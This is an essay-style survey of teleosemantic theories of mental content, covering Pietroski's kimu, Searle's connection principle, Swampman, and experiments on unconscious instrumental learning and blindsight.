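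That argument assumes that a simple animal can go wrong only by malfunctioning. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* disputes this. Organisms take bait, fall into traps and confuse food with poison, and the article treats such mistakes as distinct from malfunctions. A fish that takes a lure seems to have made a mistake even if its eyes work perfectly. This intuition favours Millikan, though someone on Neander's side could say that the mistake is in what the fish does rather than in what it represents.

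Neander's clauses have critics too. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the second clause fits her basic idea. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. Ganson objects to the requirement that what a state represents must be able to cause it. Some visual cues are only statistically related to an object's distance, yet people seem to see things as near or far. Her clauses also couldn't cover the thought that tomorrow is Tuesday, since tomorrow has never caused anyone to think of it, but Neander doesn't claim that they do. Egan explains in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that her theory is restricted to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts.

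Within those limits, Neander's strongest argument may be that the contents she assigns fit the science of vision. Mainstream theories of perception hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties, such as being edible. If the frog's state represents only food, the account leaves out that first stage.

### Flies, peaches and other kinds

Martínez thinks it was a mistake to try to pick one property on Neander's scale as the content. The frog's detector could evolve only because things that looked a certain way were usually nutritious for generations, and some mechanism had to keep those properties together. For his imaginary creature, this mechanism is the reproduction of peaches, which makes new things that are orange, round and nourishing. He proposes that the creature's state is about the kind whose members have these properties together because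 of that mechanism, namely peaches. On this view, the state misrepresents when a cardboard orange causes it.

Of the mechanisms that keep together the properties that explain selection, Martínez chooses the one that keeps the fewest other properties with them. Otherwise, if the whole earth were one self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis holds, that system would maintain both peaches and the planet's iron core, and the core would become part of the content.

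Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that patterns of light on the retina also regularly occur with peaches, and this procedure doesn't exclude them. He adds that animals can represent redness, which probably isn't a kind unified by a mechanism. His own proposal starts with Millikan's theory, which excludes the light, and collects the properties that explain the consumer's past success. The content is whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. For a dragonfly that hunts only mosquitoes, being a mosquito explains why its prey is small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why anything is nutritious. Honeybees collect water to cool the hive. Being H₂O explains why what they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools, so their state represents water.

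Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain being an aphid, so the proposal gives the content as "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on, which Artiga accepts as close enough to "a bug". It would give a similar list for a frog with a varied diet. This is less serious than the disjunction problem, because the list excludes pellets and a snap at one is still an error. But the proposal gives the single answer "fly" only under the simplifying assumption that the frog eats nothing else.

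### Whether there has to be one answer

Daniel Dennett was content in 1995 to leave such cases without a determinate answer. Papineau took the same view of creatures without beliefs and desires in a 1998 paper, also called *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, but changed his mind in 2016.

Bergman gives the fullest defence of the view that the frog's state has several contents. He compares the state to a vague word such as "bald". There may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but the word is still useful, and nobody could correctly apply it to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's state has a limited range of candidate contents, which excludes distant helicopters. He thinks his view best explains why philosophers have argued for decades about which candidate is right, without even agreeing on what a good theory should predict. High contents better explain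 why the animal behaves as it does, while low contents better reflect what it can tell apart.

Artiga worries that many states in the human brain would then lack determinate contents as well, which fits poorly with cognitive science. Bergman replies that the indeterminacy needn't extend to states that are used in inference, such as people's beliefs. This seems plausible for beliefs, since people draw different conclusions from "that is a fly" and "that is small and dark". But the reply helps less with states that people never reason from, such as the one that guides the fielder.

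### The kimu

In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a creature for which the choice of content matters much more. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so kimu with the mutation survive more often, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. The kimu of today may never have seen a snorf and wouldn't recognise one in front of them.

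Pietroski thinks it is obvious that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. On Millikan's theory, however, state B doesn't represent red at all. B helped past kimu succeed by leading them to places without snorf, so B means that there are no snorf, or fewer, in that direction. Pietroski finds it incredible that the kimu represent snorf in any way.

He backs this up with a behavioural test. If someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. This behaviour fits a desire to see red, but seemingly not a desire to avoid snorf.

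Millikan accepts that B represents fewer snorf. She replies that what a state represents needn't be what causes it. A tortoise can presumably think there is food over there. Nobody can see that something is nutritious, so some visible feature has to set off the thought. On her view, red is only the sign by which the kimu detect safety, and the flag produces a false representation of safety. She therefore predicts the same fatal walk as Pietroski does.

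So the flag doesn't refute Millikan, but it does show that the content she assigns can't predict where the kimu will go unless we add that B is a response to red. What the kimu do when they arrive may also matter. In Pietroski's story they enjoy B itself, so they would presumably stand happily by the flag as the snorf approached, and nothing they saw of the snorf would count for them as evidence that they had been wrong. That makes it hard to believe that they want safety.

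Price defends Millikan's answer differently. She thinks that we attribute contents to make behaviour reasonable, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill every morning than seeing red. But we already find it reasonable for people to climb a hill to watch the sunrise, even if avoiding snorf would be a better reason for someone who knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether contents serve to make behaviour reasonable in cognitive science, which aims to explain what an animal is able to do. On Neander's theory, the kimu represents red, as Pietroski thinks it should. Its visual system is sensitive to red and not to the absence of snorf, so selection can only have favoured it for responding to red.

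### Explaining what the kimu did not mean to do

The kimu don't intend to escape from predators, yet it is no accident that they do. Everyone in the dispute can accept that escaping snorf is a selected-effect function of the climb. On Neander's theory, escaping could be what Millikan calls an unexpressed purpose, which the kimu have but don't represent. Neander and Millikan disagree about whether B also represents the safety that explains why this purpose was worth having.

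Any explanation of why there are kimu that climb towards red has to mention the snorf. Content tied to benefit includes this information and also indicates when the climb will benefit the kimu. But the snorf may have died out years ago, and explaining why a particular kimu set off this morning requires mentioning the red on the hilltop. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, reports that various authors regard it as a mistake to use evolutionary explanations for what happens in an individual, and calls this the phylogeny fallacy. An example would be inferring from the history of the species that this kimu had a hidden wish to avoid snorf. Millikan doesn't have to make that inference, because she agrees that red sets off the state.

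Content tied to causes better predicts what an animal will do next, especially somewhere new. Someone who knew that B means "red" would expect the kimu to walk to their deaths at the flag, while someone who knew only that it means "no snorf" would expect them to keep away. But knowing that B means "red" would not explain why such an odd taste had spread. The same choice between two contents arises for an AI agent if the goal its developers rewarded always coincided with something else in training.

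In the fielder's case, a high content such as "the ball is going over my head" explains why practice preserved the state that sends her back. We could use the low content to predict which way she would run if shown a simulated ball whose angle changed in the wrong way for its course, but only if psychologists had identified the right cue, which is still in dispute. "Small, dark and moving" is likewise only an approximate description of what makes a frog snap.

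## Whether content depends on consciousness, 1987 to the present

Philosophers who disagree about what the frog's state represents mostly agree that it represents something, whether or not frogs are conscious. John Searle denies this because he thinks a state that could never become conscious has no content, so a history of selection can't determine what it represents. Other philosophers think that content comes from experience. If Searle is right, selection and learning may still explain why the fielder runs back, but the state that guides her might not represent anything.

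### Searle's connection principle

The claim that any unconscious state with content must be accessible to consciousness in principle is what Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, calls the connection principle. Two years later Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, set out the argument at greater length. He begins with a contrast. Someone who isn't thinking about the Eiffel Tower still believes that it is in Paris. Her nerve fibres also have sheaths of myelin, which her mental life depends on. She is conscious of neither the belief nor the myelin, but only the belief is mental. Searle asks what makes the difference, and argues roughly as follows:

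1. Some things only behave as if they had mental states, as water does when it "finds" the easiest way down a hill. Unconscious beliefs and desires are not like this. They are real mental states, and we couldn't explain anything by them if they weren't.
2. Every real mental state with content represents things in some particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O.
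3. No description of behaviour or of neurons amounts to an aspectual shape. Anything the man does to get water, for example, is also a way of getting H₂O.
4. While a state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but neurons and what they are doing.
5. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it is able to cause a conscious thought with that shape.

On Searle's account, a man in dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado because his brain can make him think so consciously, much as a liquid can be poisonous while still in the bottle. Repression or brain damage may keep the thought from ever occurring, but Searle still counts the belief as accessible in principle. In *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, Kriegel (2003) suggests that "in principle" should mean that the laws of psychology allow the state to be conscious. Bare possibility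 would be too weak a requirement, since even an amoeba could perhaps be conscious in that sense.

The principle threatens much of cognitive science, which explains speech and vision by rules and inferences that nobody could become conscious of. Searle proposes to explain a pattern of behaviour instead by the physical mechanism that causes it and by its function in the life of the organism, with no inner representation of a rule producing it. He compares this to the way evolutionary biology replaced earlier explanations that credited nature with purposes. Millikan could accept much of his proposal, because she also thinks nothing in the male hoverfly represents the rule he follows. They disagree about the state that registers where the female is. Millikan thinks it has content, while Searle would say so only if the fly could be conscious of it.

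A teleosemanticist can object that Searle's replacements leave out error. Suppose psychologists show the fielder a simulated ball whose angle changes in the wrong way for its course, and she runs back when the ball is going to land in front of her. To explain why a working mechanism sent her the wrong way, we have to say that its past successes depended on the ball going over her head, and that this time it wasn't. On Millikan's theory, that condition is the content of her state. Searle could accept this explanation and still refuse to call the condition content, since it doesn't include any particular way of representing the ball. The example shows that states which never become conscious can have conditions of success, but not that having such a condition is the same as having a thought.

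### Problems with accessibility in principle

Searle considers imaginary people whose brains go into exactly the state that makes the rest of us want water. They look for water, but the structure of their brains prevents them from ever becoming conscious of wanting it. He argues that their desire is still accessible to consciousness in principle, because that brain state can cause a conscious desire and is only being blocked from doing so. He says the same about blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they can't see.

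This reply makes the principle hard to apply. We can imagine another fielder whose brain uses the same state to set her speed but who is conscious of the changing angle. By Searle's reasoning, the ordinary fielder's state would then also be accessible in principle, as would almost any state that cognitive scientists have proposed. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised a similar problem in 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), they argued that no account of being potentially conscious makes Searle's claims both plausible and a threat to cognitive science.

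Searle's own example of an unconscious reason raises a different difficulty. A hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after he comes out of the trance. The man later does so, explaining that he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepts that the man is acting on an unconscious intention to do what the hypnotist told him. But on Searle's theory, the aspectual shape of that intention consists only in a capacity to cause a conscious thought, which the man isn't having. The capacity seems to do nothing to make him crawl. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) concludes that Searle's unconscious states lack the aspectual shape they would need in psychological explanations, and Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that the theory is incompatible with unconscious mental causation. Searle could say that the neurons that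 would cause the conscious thought also cause the crawling. That may well be true, but then the neurons explain the behaviour and the aspectual shape merely accompanies them. Dretske had much the same trouble showing that the content of the rat's state makes it press the lever.

Teleosemanticists will mainly want to reject the third step. Kriegel, who has some sympathy with Searle's conclusion, points out that neurons also have causal, informational and teleological relations to the animal's surroundings, and that many philosophers take these relations to be the source of content. Searle answers with W. V. O. Quine's example that whatever relation a person's neurons have to rabbits, they also have to undetached parts of rabbits, so the relation can't make a belief about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. Kriegel replies by asking what makes a *conscious* thought about rabbits. If some natural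 relation does, an unconscious state might have the same relation, and if none does, Searle has given up trying to explain the mind as part of nature.

This is a problem for Searle, but it doesn't establish what the natural relation is. Teleosemanticists may not have to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of their theories, they generally aim to explain what a state refers to, not how the state presents it. Kriegel also mentions a more modest position. A fish that flees from a whale may be in a state that carries information about the whale, even though there is no fact about whether the state represents a whale or undetached whale parts. One could then deny that the state has content in the full sense and still use the information to explain why the fish fled.

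### Content from experience

Searle's argument concerns what unconscious states lack, whereas defenders of phenomenal intentionality start from conscious states. They hold that some of these states are about something simply because of what it is like to be in them. Most also hold that all other content depends at least partly on content of this kind.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) begin with ordinary experience. When someone sees a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen appears to be at a certain place in the room. Horgan and Tienson claim that thoughts also have an experiential character of their own. Thinking that rabbits have tails, they say, is a different experience from having the corresponding thought about collections of undetached rabbit parts.

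They then ask the reader to imagine a creature whose experience is exactly like the reader's own throughout its existence, even if it is only a brain in a vat. The argument has four main steps:

1. If it looks to you as if a picture is hanging crooked, your experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of you. The same condition applies to the creature's experience.
2. The creature also has the experience of accepting what it seems to see, so it shares your beliefs about what you perceive.
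3. Because it also has the same experiences of thinking, it shares many of your other beliefs.
4. Experience alone therefore fixes a great deal of mental content.

Horgan and Tienson also argue that things outside the head can cause experience, but that experience doesn't otherwise depend on them. They conclude that teleological theories, and any others that base all content on connections to the outside world, are "deeply mistaken".

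The later steps are weaker than the first. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) see too little reason to think that experience determines what people believe about what they perceive, and some reason to doubt that it determines the content of other thoughts. When Robert Wilson introspected while thinking that George Bush was president, he noticed sounds and images from one of Bush's speeches. After doodling and walking around the room, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing of the kind. Other philosophers report richer experiences of thinking, and it is hard to see how either side could show that the other was introspecting badly. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some content comes from experience.

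What defenders of the approach say about unconscious states varies a good deal:

| Philosopher | Where the content of an unconscious state comes from | What this implies for the state that guides the fielder |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Its capacity to cause a conscious thought | It has content only if it could become conscious |
| Horgan and Tienson | Its functional relations to conscious states | It can have content if it is suitably connected to her experience |
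| Kriegel, in later work | How a possible, ideally rational interpreter with conscious states would interpret it | It has whatever content that interpreter would give it |
| Mendelovici | Nowhere, since only experience has content | It has none, unless it is an experience she is unaware of |
| Millikan, for comparison | The past successes of the systems that use it | It is about the ball's course |

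*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the approach a "nonstarter" as a general account, because so much content is unconscious. That conclusion is premature, since only the strongest version limits content to experience, and Mendelovici would deny that there is any unconscious content to explain. But the other versions have to explain how unconscious states get their content. Kriegel's interpreter, for instance, would need some basis for choosing between interpretations, and the history of selection could be part of it. His theory might then give the fielder's state the same content as a teleosemantic theory does.

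### What experience leaves open

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality often argue that only experience can make content determinate. They also apply this to Kripke's puzzle, claiming that a person means "plus" instead of "quus" because of her experience of meaning it, and not because of anything about her brain, dispositions or environment. Adam Pautz, who supports the general approach, objects that this argument works only if all the physical facts together leave content indeterminate and experience makes it determinate. Experience would then have to be something over and above the physical facts, so anyone who thinks the mind is physical has a reason to reject one of the argument's assumptions.

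Pautz and Mendelovici's argument from colour is harder for teleosemanticists to answer. On a teleological theory, an experience of red presumably represents something like the way a surface reflects light. They object that red looks like a simple quality spread over the surface, not like a way of reflecting light. A teleosemanticist can reply that a state may be about a way of reflecting light without presenting it as one, just as people thought about water before they knew any chemistry. This answers the objection about what the experience refers to, but teleosemanticists still need another explanation of how red looks.

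Experience alone may not settle what a state refers to. Horgan and Tienson acknowledge that you and your duplicate could be looking at different pictures, and that in one sense the accuracy of each experience then depends on the picture that person is looking at. Brian Loar, who also defended phenomenal intentionality, thought that experience only purports to refer to things. He held that what it actually refers to and whether it is true depend on relations to the outside world, although the person's experience affects which relations count. Katalin Farkas and David Pitt reject this concession.

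If Loar is right, a history of selection could supply some of the relations he needs, and the two kinds of theory would no longer be complete rivals. Teleosemantics can also give the expected answer about brains in vats that have a history, though cases with no history are difficult for it. If someone removed a woman's brain last week and connected it to a computer, her beliefs about the beach would be false but would still have the content that her history gave them.

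### Swampman

Donald Davidson supplied that case in 1987, as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which was historical but not teleological. By sheer coincidence, particles come together to form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, later known as Swampman. He goes home, and Davidson's friends notice nothing unusual. On standard teleosemantic theories, however, he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, and his apparently witty remarks are about nothing. He would catch a ball exactly as Davidson would have, but without intending to catch it. (A copy that someone made with a machine would be a different case, because its structure would have a history in the original, and the same question arises about copied neural networks.)

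Boorse's accidental lions raise the same problem, but Swampman also raises a question about consciousness. Many philosophers think that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on their physical make-up at that moment. If they are right and content depends on history, a bee's dance could have content even if bees have no experience, and Swampman would have experience without content. The second possibility is much stranger, because if Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that there is something red, and that is already a state that could be accurate or inaccurate.

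Dretske avoided this result in 1995 by denying that experience depends only on a person's present make-up, which let him say that Swampman has neither content nor experience. But he then has to accept that Swampman feels nothing when he burns his hand and screams. Neander in 1996 and Papineau in 2021 instead denied that a conscious being must have states with content. They have to explain how Swampman can have a sensation of red without it seeming to him that anything is red.

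Philosophers also differ over how much it matters that most people think Swampman would have beliefs. Millikan and Neander, both writing in 1996, hold that this intuition is false. They think a Swampman with beliefs is impossible in the same way as water that isn't H₂O, which was easy to imagine in 1700 but couldn't have existed if water is H₂O. The hidden nature of water is inside it, while on their view the hidden nature of belief lies in the past. But biology has other categories that depend on the past, since nothing can be an offspring without having had parents. Neander also explains why the intuition is so strong. Anything in nature as intricate as Swampman's eyes would be the product of selection, so people habitually assume that such things have functions, even in this case, where the usual explanation doesn't apply.

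Papineau argued in 2001 that the intuition about Swampman may be true but doesn't matter, because he offers teleosemantics as a theory of what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. In the same way, one can say what something is made of without saying what it might have been made of. Some critics reply that there are actual cases resembling Swampman, or that for all we know there could be. Schulte argues that admitting even a possible Swampman with beliefs defeats the purpose of the theory, which is to reduce content to functions. This objection seems strong. If a creature could have beliefs without any history of selection, then having beliefs is apparently not the same as having such a history. Millikan's answer is harder to accept but fits better with the aim of teleosemantics.

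### Dretske on conscious states

Dretske's answer to Swampman is part of a wider theory that treats experience as a kind of representation. Horgan and Tienson explain content in terms of experience. Dretske does the reverse, though he adds further conditions, because a thermostat represents the temperature but presumably feels nothing. He bases content on functions and functions on history, so on his theory history also helps determine what someone experiences.

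Dretske also had an unusual view of what makes a state conscious. He thought a state is conscious if it makes the person aware of something, even if the person isn't aware of the state itself. When the fielder sees the ball, her experience is conscious because it makes her aware of the ball. She doesn't also have to notice the experience. Some philosophers, such as David Armstrong and David Rosenthal, hold instead that a state is conscious if the person has another state that is about it.

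On this view, a person can be in a conscious state without knowing that she is in it. The state that sets the fielder's speed may therefore be conscious even though she can't describe it. Whether it is conscious depends on whether it makes her aware of something. In 2006 Dretske proposed that a person is aware of something if information about it is available to her as a reason for what she does. By this test, the fielder is aware of the ball's course, which she would give as her reason for running back, but not of the angle of her gaze.

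The test depends on the distinction between a person's reasons for doing something and the reasons why she does it, which Ludwig accused Dretske of neglecting in his account of the rat. The test also shows why the dispute about the frog matters. If the state that guides the fielder is about the ball's course, as Millikan's theory implies, she is aware of what it represents even though she knows nothing about the state itself, but she is not aware of what it represents if it is about the angle.

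### Functions without history

Some philosophers keep the idea that content depends on functions but reject the historical definition of a function. Bence Nanay does so for pragmatic representations, his term for those that guide actions most directly. On his theory, such a state represents that something is the case if and only if carrying that information would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states can meet this condition on his first day, since information about an oncoming car would help him survive. Researchers can also use the theory to say what an animal's states represent without finding out what happened to its ancestors.

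Because Nanay's definition uses the word "would", he can say that a failing heart has the function of pumping, since pumping would help its owner. But filtering blood would also help an owner whose kidneys were failing, and that isn't what hearts are for, so he has to limit which possibilities count. Marc Artiga and Justin Garson have criticised his theory of functions. The fielder presents a more ordinary problem, because it isn't clear that catching cricket balls contributes to her fitness, even though the state that sets her speed guides her action as directly as any state could.

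Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On his theory, a sensory state represents that something is the case if the system that produces it has the function of making it carry that information and the state can guide behaviour accordingly. His definition of functions reduces the role of history but does not entirely remove it, because the population in which a contribution must be regular may include past organisms.

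Fabian Hundertmark argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2024) that every theory that leaves out history faces a dilemma. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he focuses mainly on Nanay's theory and one by Timothy Schroeder, and traces the difficulty to their requirement that the producers or consumers of representations have certain dispositions. This requirement might make error hard to explain, because a system can be damaged so badly that it loses the disposition to respond correctly. If its states also lose their content, they can no longer misrepresent anything. If they keep it, something other than the system's present dispositions must determine what it is supposed to do, which is the role historical theories give to past selection.

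A theory of content that leaves out history also changes what content can explain. On a theory like Nanay's, the state that makes an accidental duplicate of Dretske's rat press the lever might well represent the light. But no training connected that state to the pressing, so its content wouldn't explain why the state makes the rat press the lever.

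## Experiments on behaviour without awareness or intention

Dretske's account doesn't require the trained rat to notice how training is changing it. If people learn the same way, rewards they once received could explain things they do without knowing why. Psychologists have looked for such cases since the 1950s, and some of their best-known results have not held up well.

A learner could be unaware of the cue she responds to, of her own movement, or of the fact that the movement brings a reward. Awareness of the cue matters most for Dretske's theory. Psychologists call learning from the results of one's actions instrumental learning. If people can learn this way only when they consciously perceive the cue, then in humans the states his theory covers would be conscious when learning recruited them, even if they later worked without awareness. His theory could still be true, but it would not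 cover people who learn to respond to something they have never consciously perceived.

### A twitch too small to notice

Millikan imagined coming to blink more often because someone rewarded her blinks with a smile, without ever thinking that she blinked to get smiles. Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959), in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects without Their Observation*, tested a similar case with a real movement. They attached electrodes to people's left hands and amplified the voltage from the muscles a million times. While each person listened to music, an experimenter watched a meter and picked out a thumb twitch that raised the voltage by only one to three millionths of a volt and happened at most once every minute or two. Then a loud hum came on over the music. For an hour, whenever the twitch occurred, the experimenter pressed a key that stopped the hum for 15 seconds,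 or postponed it by the same amount if it was already off.

The researchers tested 24 adults but got usable records from only 12, because equipment failed or people fidgeted. They divided the 12 into groups of three and told each group something different:

| What the group knew | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the twitch; they thought the study was about noise and bodily tension | All three twitched more often, and none realised that they controlled the noise |
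| Some invisibly small response would stop the noise | All three twitched more often, but two gave up looking for the response and the third settled on the wrong one |
| The response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb | One twitched more often; the other two made so many deliberate twitches that the small one had little chance to occur |
| The same, and they could watch the meter for the first half-hour | All three twitched more often and stopped the noise far more than the other groups |

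The person who settled on the wrong response believed the noise stopped after they made slight rowing movements with both hands, wriggled both ankles, shifted their jaw to the left, and breathed out.

Hefferline and colleagues reported that trying to twitch hindered two people and that the meter helped. ABAI's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind… But Not Out of the Reach*, a blog post from an association of behaviour analysts, contradicts this by claiming that all four groups performed similarly and that awareness therefore added nothing. According to the same post, the psychologist William Brewer still maintained in 1974 that conditioning in people works through "higher mental processes".

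Three people per group is very few. The study also had no group for whom the hum came and went regardless of what their thumbs did, so it can't rule out that a loud hum simply makes muscles twitch more. But if the effect is real, the twitch is behaviour with a purpose that no state of the agent represents. Learning gave the twitch the function of stopping the noise. The person who made rowing movements did want to stop the noise and had a theory about how to do it, but the theory didn't involve the thumb.

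### Learning from symbols that nobody could see

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, hid the cue instead of the movement. They flashed an unfamiliar symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a scrambled pattern before and after it to keep it from awareness. Participants then chose between a safe response, which won nothing, and a risky one, which won £1, lost £1 or did neither, depending on the symbol. The researchers told participants that the outcome depended on a hidden symbol and encouraged them to follow their intuition.

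Each of the 20 people did three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols in each session. Anyone who guessed, or always responded in the same way, would win nothing on average. The participants won an average of £7.50, and by the end they chose correctly 63 per cent of the time. When they finally saw the symbols, they liked the winning ones better than the losing ones, although nobody remembered seeing any of them.

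The researchers modelled this with a standard rule from machine learning called Q-learning. The rule keeps a value Q for each symbol and, whenever the person takes the risk, changes it in proportion to how surprising the outcome was:

new Q = old Q + α × (outcome − old Q)

If α is 0.2, for example, a symbol that starts at 0 has a value of 0.2 after one win and 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36 after a second. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, correlated with both the values and the surprises that the model calculated. The rule contains no statement that this symbol predicts money, so it is a good candidate for the kind of learning Dretske described.

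If the result is sound, it is an example of a state with content that the agent can't access. Some state in each person distinguished the winning symbol from the losing one and affected the choice, yet the person couldn't report it. But only the symbol was hidden from them. They knew they were trying to win money and that their responses affected the outcome.

### What an awareness test can miss

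The result depends on people having been unaware of the symbols. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from 32 researchers with differing views, describes two ways to test awareness. In a subjective measure, people report what they experienced, for instance on a four-point scale from "no experience" to a clear image. In an objective measure, they judge the stimulus, and researchers check whether they do better than chance.

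Pessiglione and colleagues used an objective measure. They flashed two masked symbols and asked whether there was any difference between them. People were right 48 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated d′, a measure of sensitivity that corrects for a general tendency to give one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is how often someone says "different" when the symbols differ, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says it when they don't. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The average d′ was 0.08, about what someone would score by saying "different" for 53 per cent of the pairs that differed and 50 per cent of those that didn't.

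Failing to find awareness in that test is weak evidence that there was none. The test had 120 trials, so a person had to get at least 71 right for her score to differ significantly from chance. Suppose that 100 people can each see just enough to be right 55 per cent of the time. Only about 20 of them would score 71 or more. If researchers dropped those 20, the remaining 80 would look unaware, although they could see as well as the others. This is a form of regression to the mean, because the people kept had low scores partly through bad luck. Any learning that their slight awareness made possible would then look unconscious.

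Pessiglione and colleagues excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols, scored above chance on the test and won unusually large sums, so glimpsing the symbols evidently helps. Among the other 20, people who did better on the test did not win significantly more money. The correlation was 0.26, but with so few people it would have had to exceed about 0.44 to be significant.

The problem is widespread. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies that averaged 82 trials for testing awareness and 335 for testing the effect of the stimulus. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 181 awareness tests from studies in which people search displays for a target and get faster at displays that repeat. They concluded that small samples can lead researchers to miss real awareness. Shanks (2016),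 in *Regressive research*, warns that researchers often find that a group was somewhat aware, then analyse only the people or trials that seemed to lack awareness. Regression to the mean can then mislead them into seeing unconscious influences on behaviour.

Objective tests can also overestimate awareness, because someone might score above chance through unconscious processing. And if researchers hide the stimulus so thoroughly that everyone scores at chance, the brain may have too little information left to learn from. Stockart and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure on every trial where possible, but acknowledge that the results can conflict and that there is no agreed way to decide which is right.

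### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have mostly failed to find learning from masked cues. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) found none in either of the two experiments in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*. The first used a more sensitive version of the 2008 task. The second hid the cues by continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye from awareness. The cue could then stay on while the person responded and received the reward, which was now something people naturally want instead of money.

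*Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) then followed the original design in a registered replication, for which researchers submit their plan before collecting data. The replication failed, according to FORRT's entry on *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* in an atlas of replication attempts. Another study, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, measured people's heartbeats. Their hearts slowed after a mistake when they could see the cues but not when the cues were masked, and again they learned only from cues they could see.

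Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, also tested whether people could act on masked cues they had already learned about in plain view. Pressing a key always brought a reward for one symbol and a penalty for the other. With visible symbols, people reached an average d′ of 2.90, roughly the score from pressing for 93 per cent of the rewarding symbols and 7 per cent of the others. With masked symbols, the average was 0.03. The researchers calculated that this result was about 17 times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned as much as expected. When the researchers masked the symbols that people had already learned about in plain view, the correct responses disappeared too.

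These null results are more informative than a null result on a small awareness test. The 2024 study found no evidence of unconscious learning, even though it excluded trials on which people saw the cue, and errors in that kind of selection tend to create false evidence of such learning. Its conclusion also holds for an effect as small as a d′ of 0.32, less than half the size the researchers estimated from the 2008 results. A still smaller effect could exist, or the masking could have been too strong.

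The failures also come mostly from one overlapping group of researchers, although a different team reported the same result in 2018. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, however, reports that people did learn from masked arrows, accepting a gamble more often after the arrow that predicted a win than after the one that predicted a loss. The effect vanished when a shape flashed on the other side of the screen just before the arrow and drew their attention away. Arrows are simple and familiar, unlike the symbols in the failed replications, which may have made them easier to learn from. On balance, people probably learn little or nothing in this way from cues they can't consciously see.

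That would not mean people have to understand what they are learning. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people saw everything clearly and learned to get rewards without being explicitly aware of what predicted them. It also cites two patients with temporal lobe damage who couldn't form memories they could report. They still learned which responses to make, though they couldn't describe the task.

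The fielder is more like these people than like someone looking at a masked symbol. She watches the ball the whole time and just doesn't know which feature of the scene is guiding her. So even if instrumental learning requires people to see the cue, Dretske's account could still explain how a feature of something they see comes to control their behaviour without their being able to name that feature.

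### Walking round obstacles without seeing them

Two strokes destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of the patient TN's brain and left him clinically blind across his whole field of view. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues describe how he walked down a long corridor where they had placed obstacles. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, they told him that the corridor was empty and that he wouldn't need his cane, and he agreed reluctantly. He stepped round a box and avoided a tripod while a researcher walked behind him in case he stumbled. Afterwards he didn't know what he had avoided.

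Blindsight like TN's is better evidence than the masking experiments that a state can have content and guide action without the agent having access to it. TN couldn't have intended to go round a box that he didn't know was there. If evolution shaped the surviving pathways from his eyes to guide walking, a teleosemanticist can say that some state in him represented an obstacle on one side. That state would misrepresent if a shadow on the floor made him step aside in the same way.

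The evidence still comes from one man in one corridor. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, mentions that he might have used echoes to find his way, but calls this extremely unlikely because the experiment was silent.

A more serious objection is that people with blindsight may consciously see something. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they have severely degraded conscious vision, and that they deny seeing because the experience is too faint and strange for them to count as seeing. This is an example of what Stockart and colleagues call the criterion problem, in which two people with the same borderline experience can give different reports because one is more cautious.

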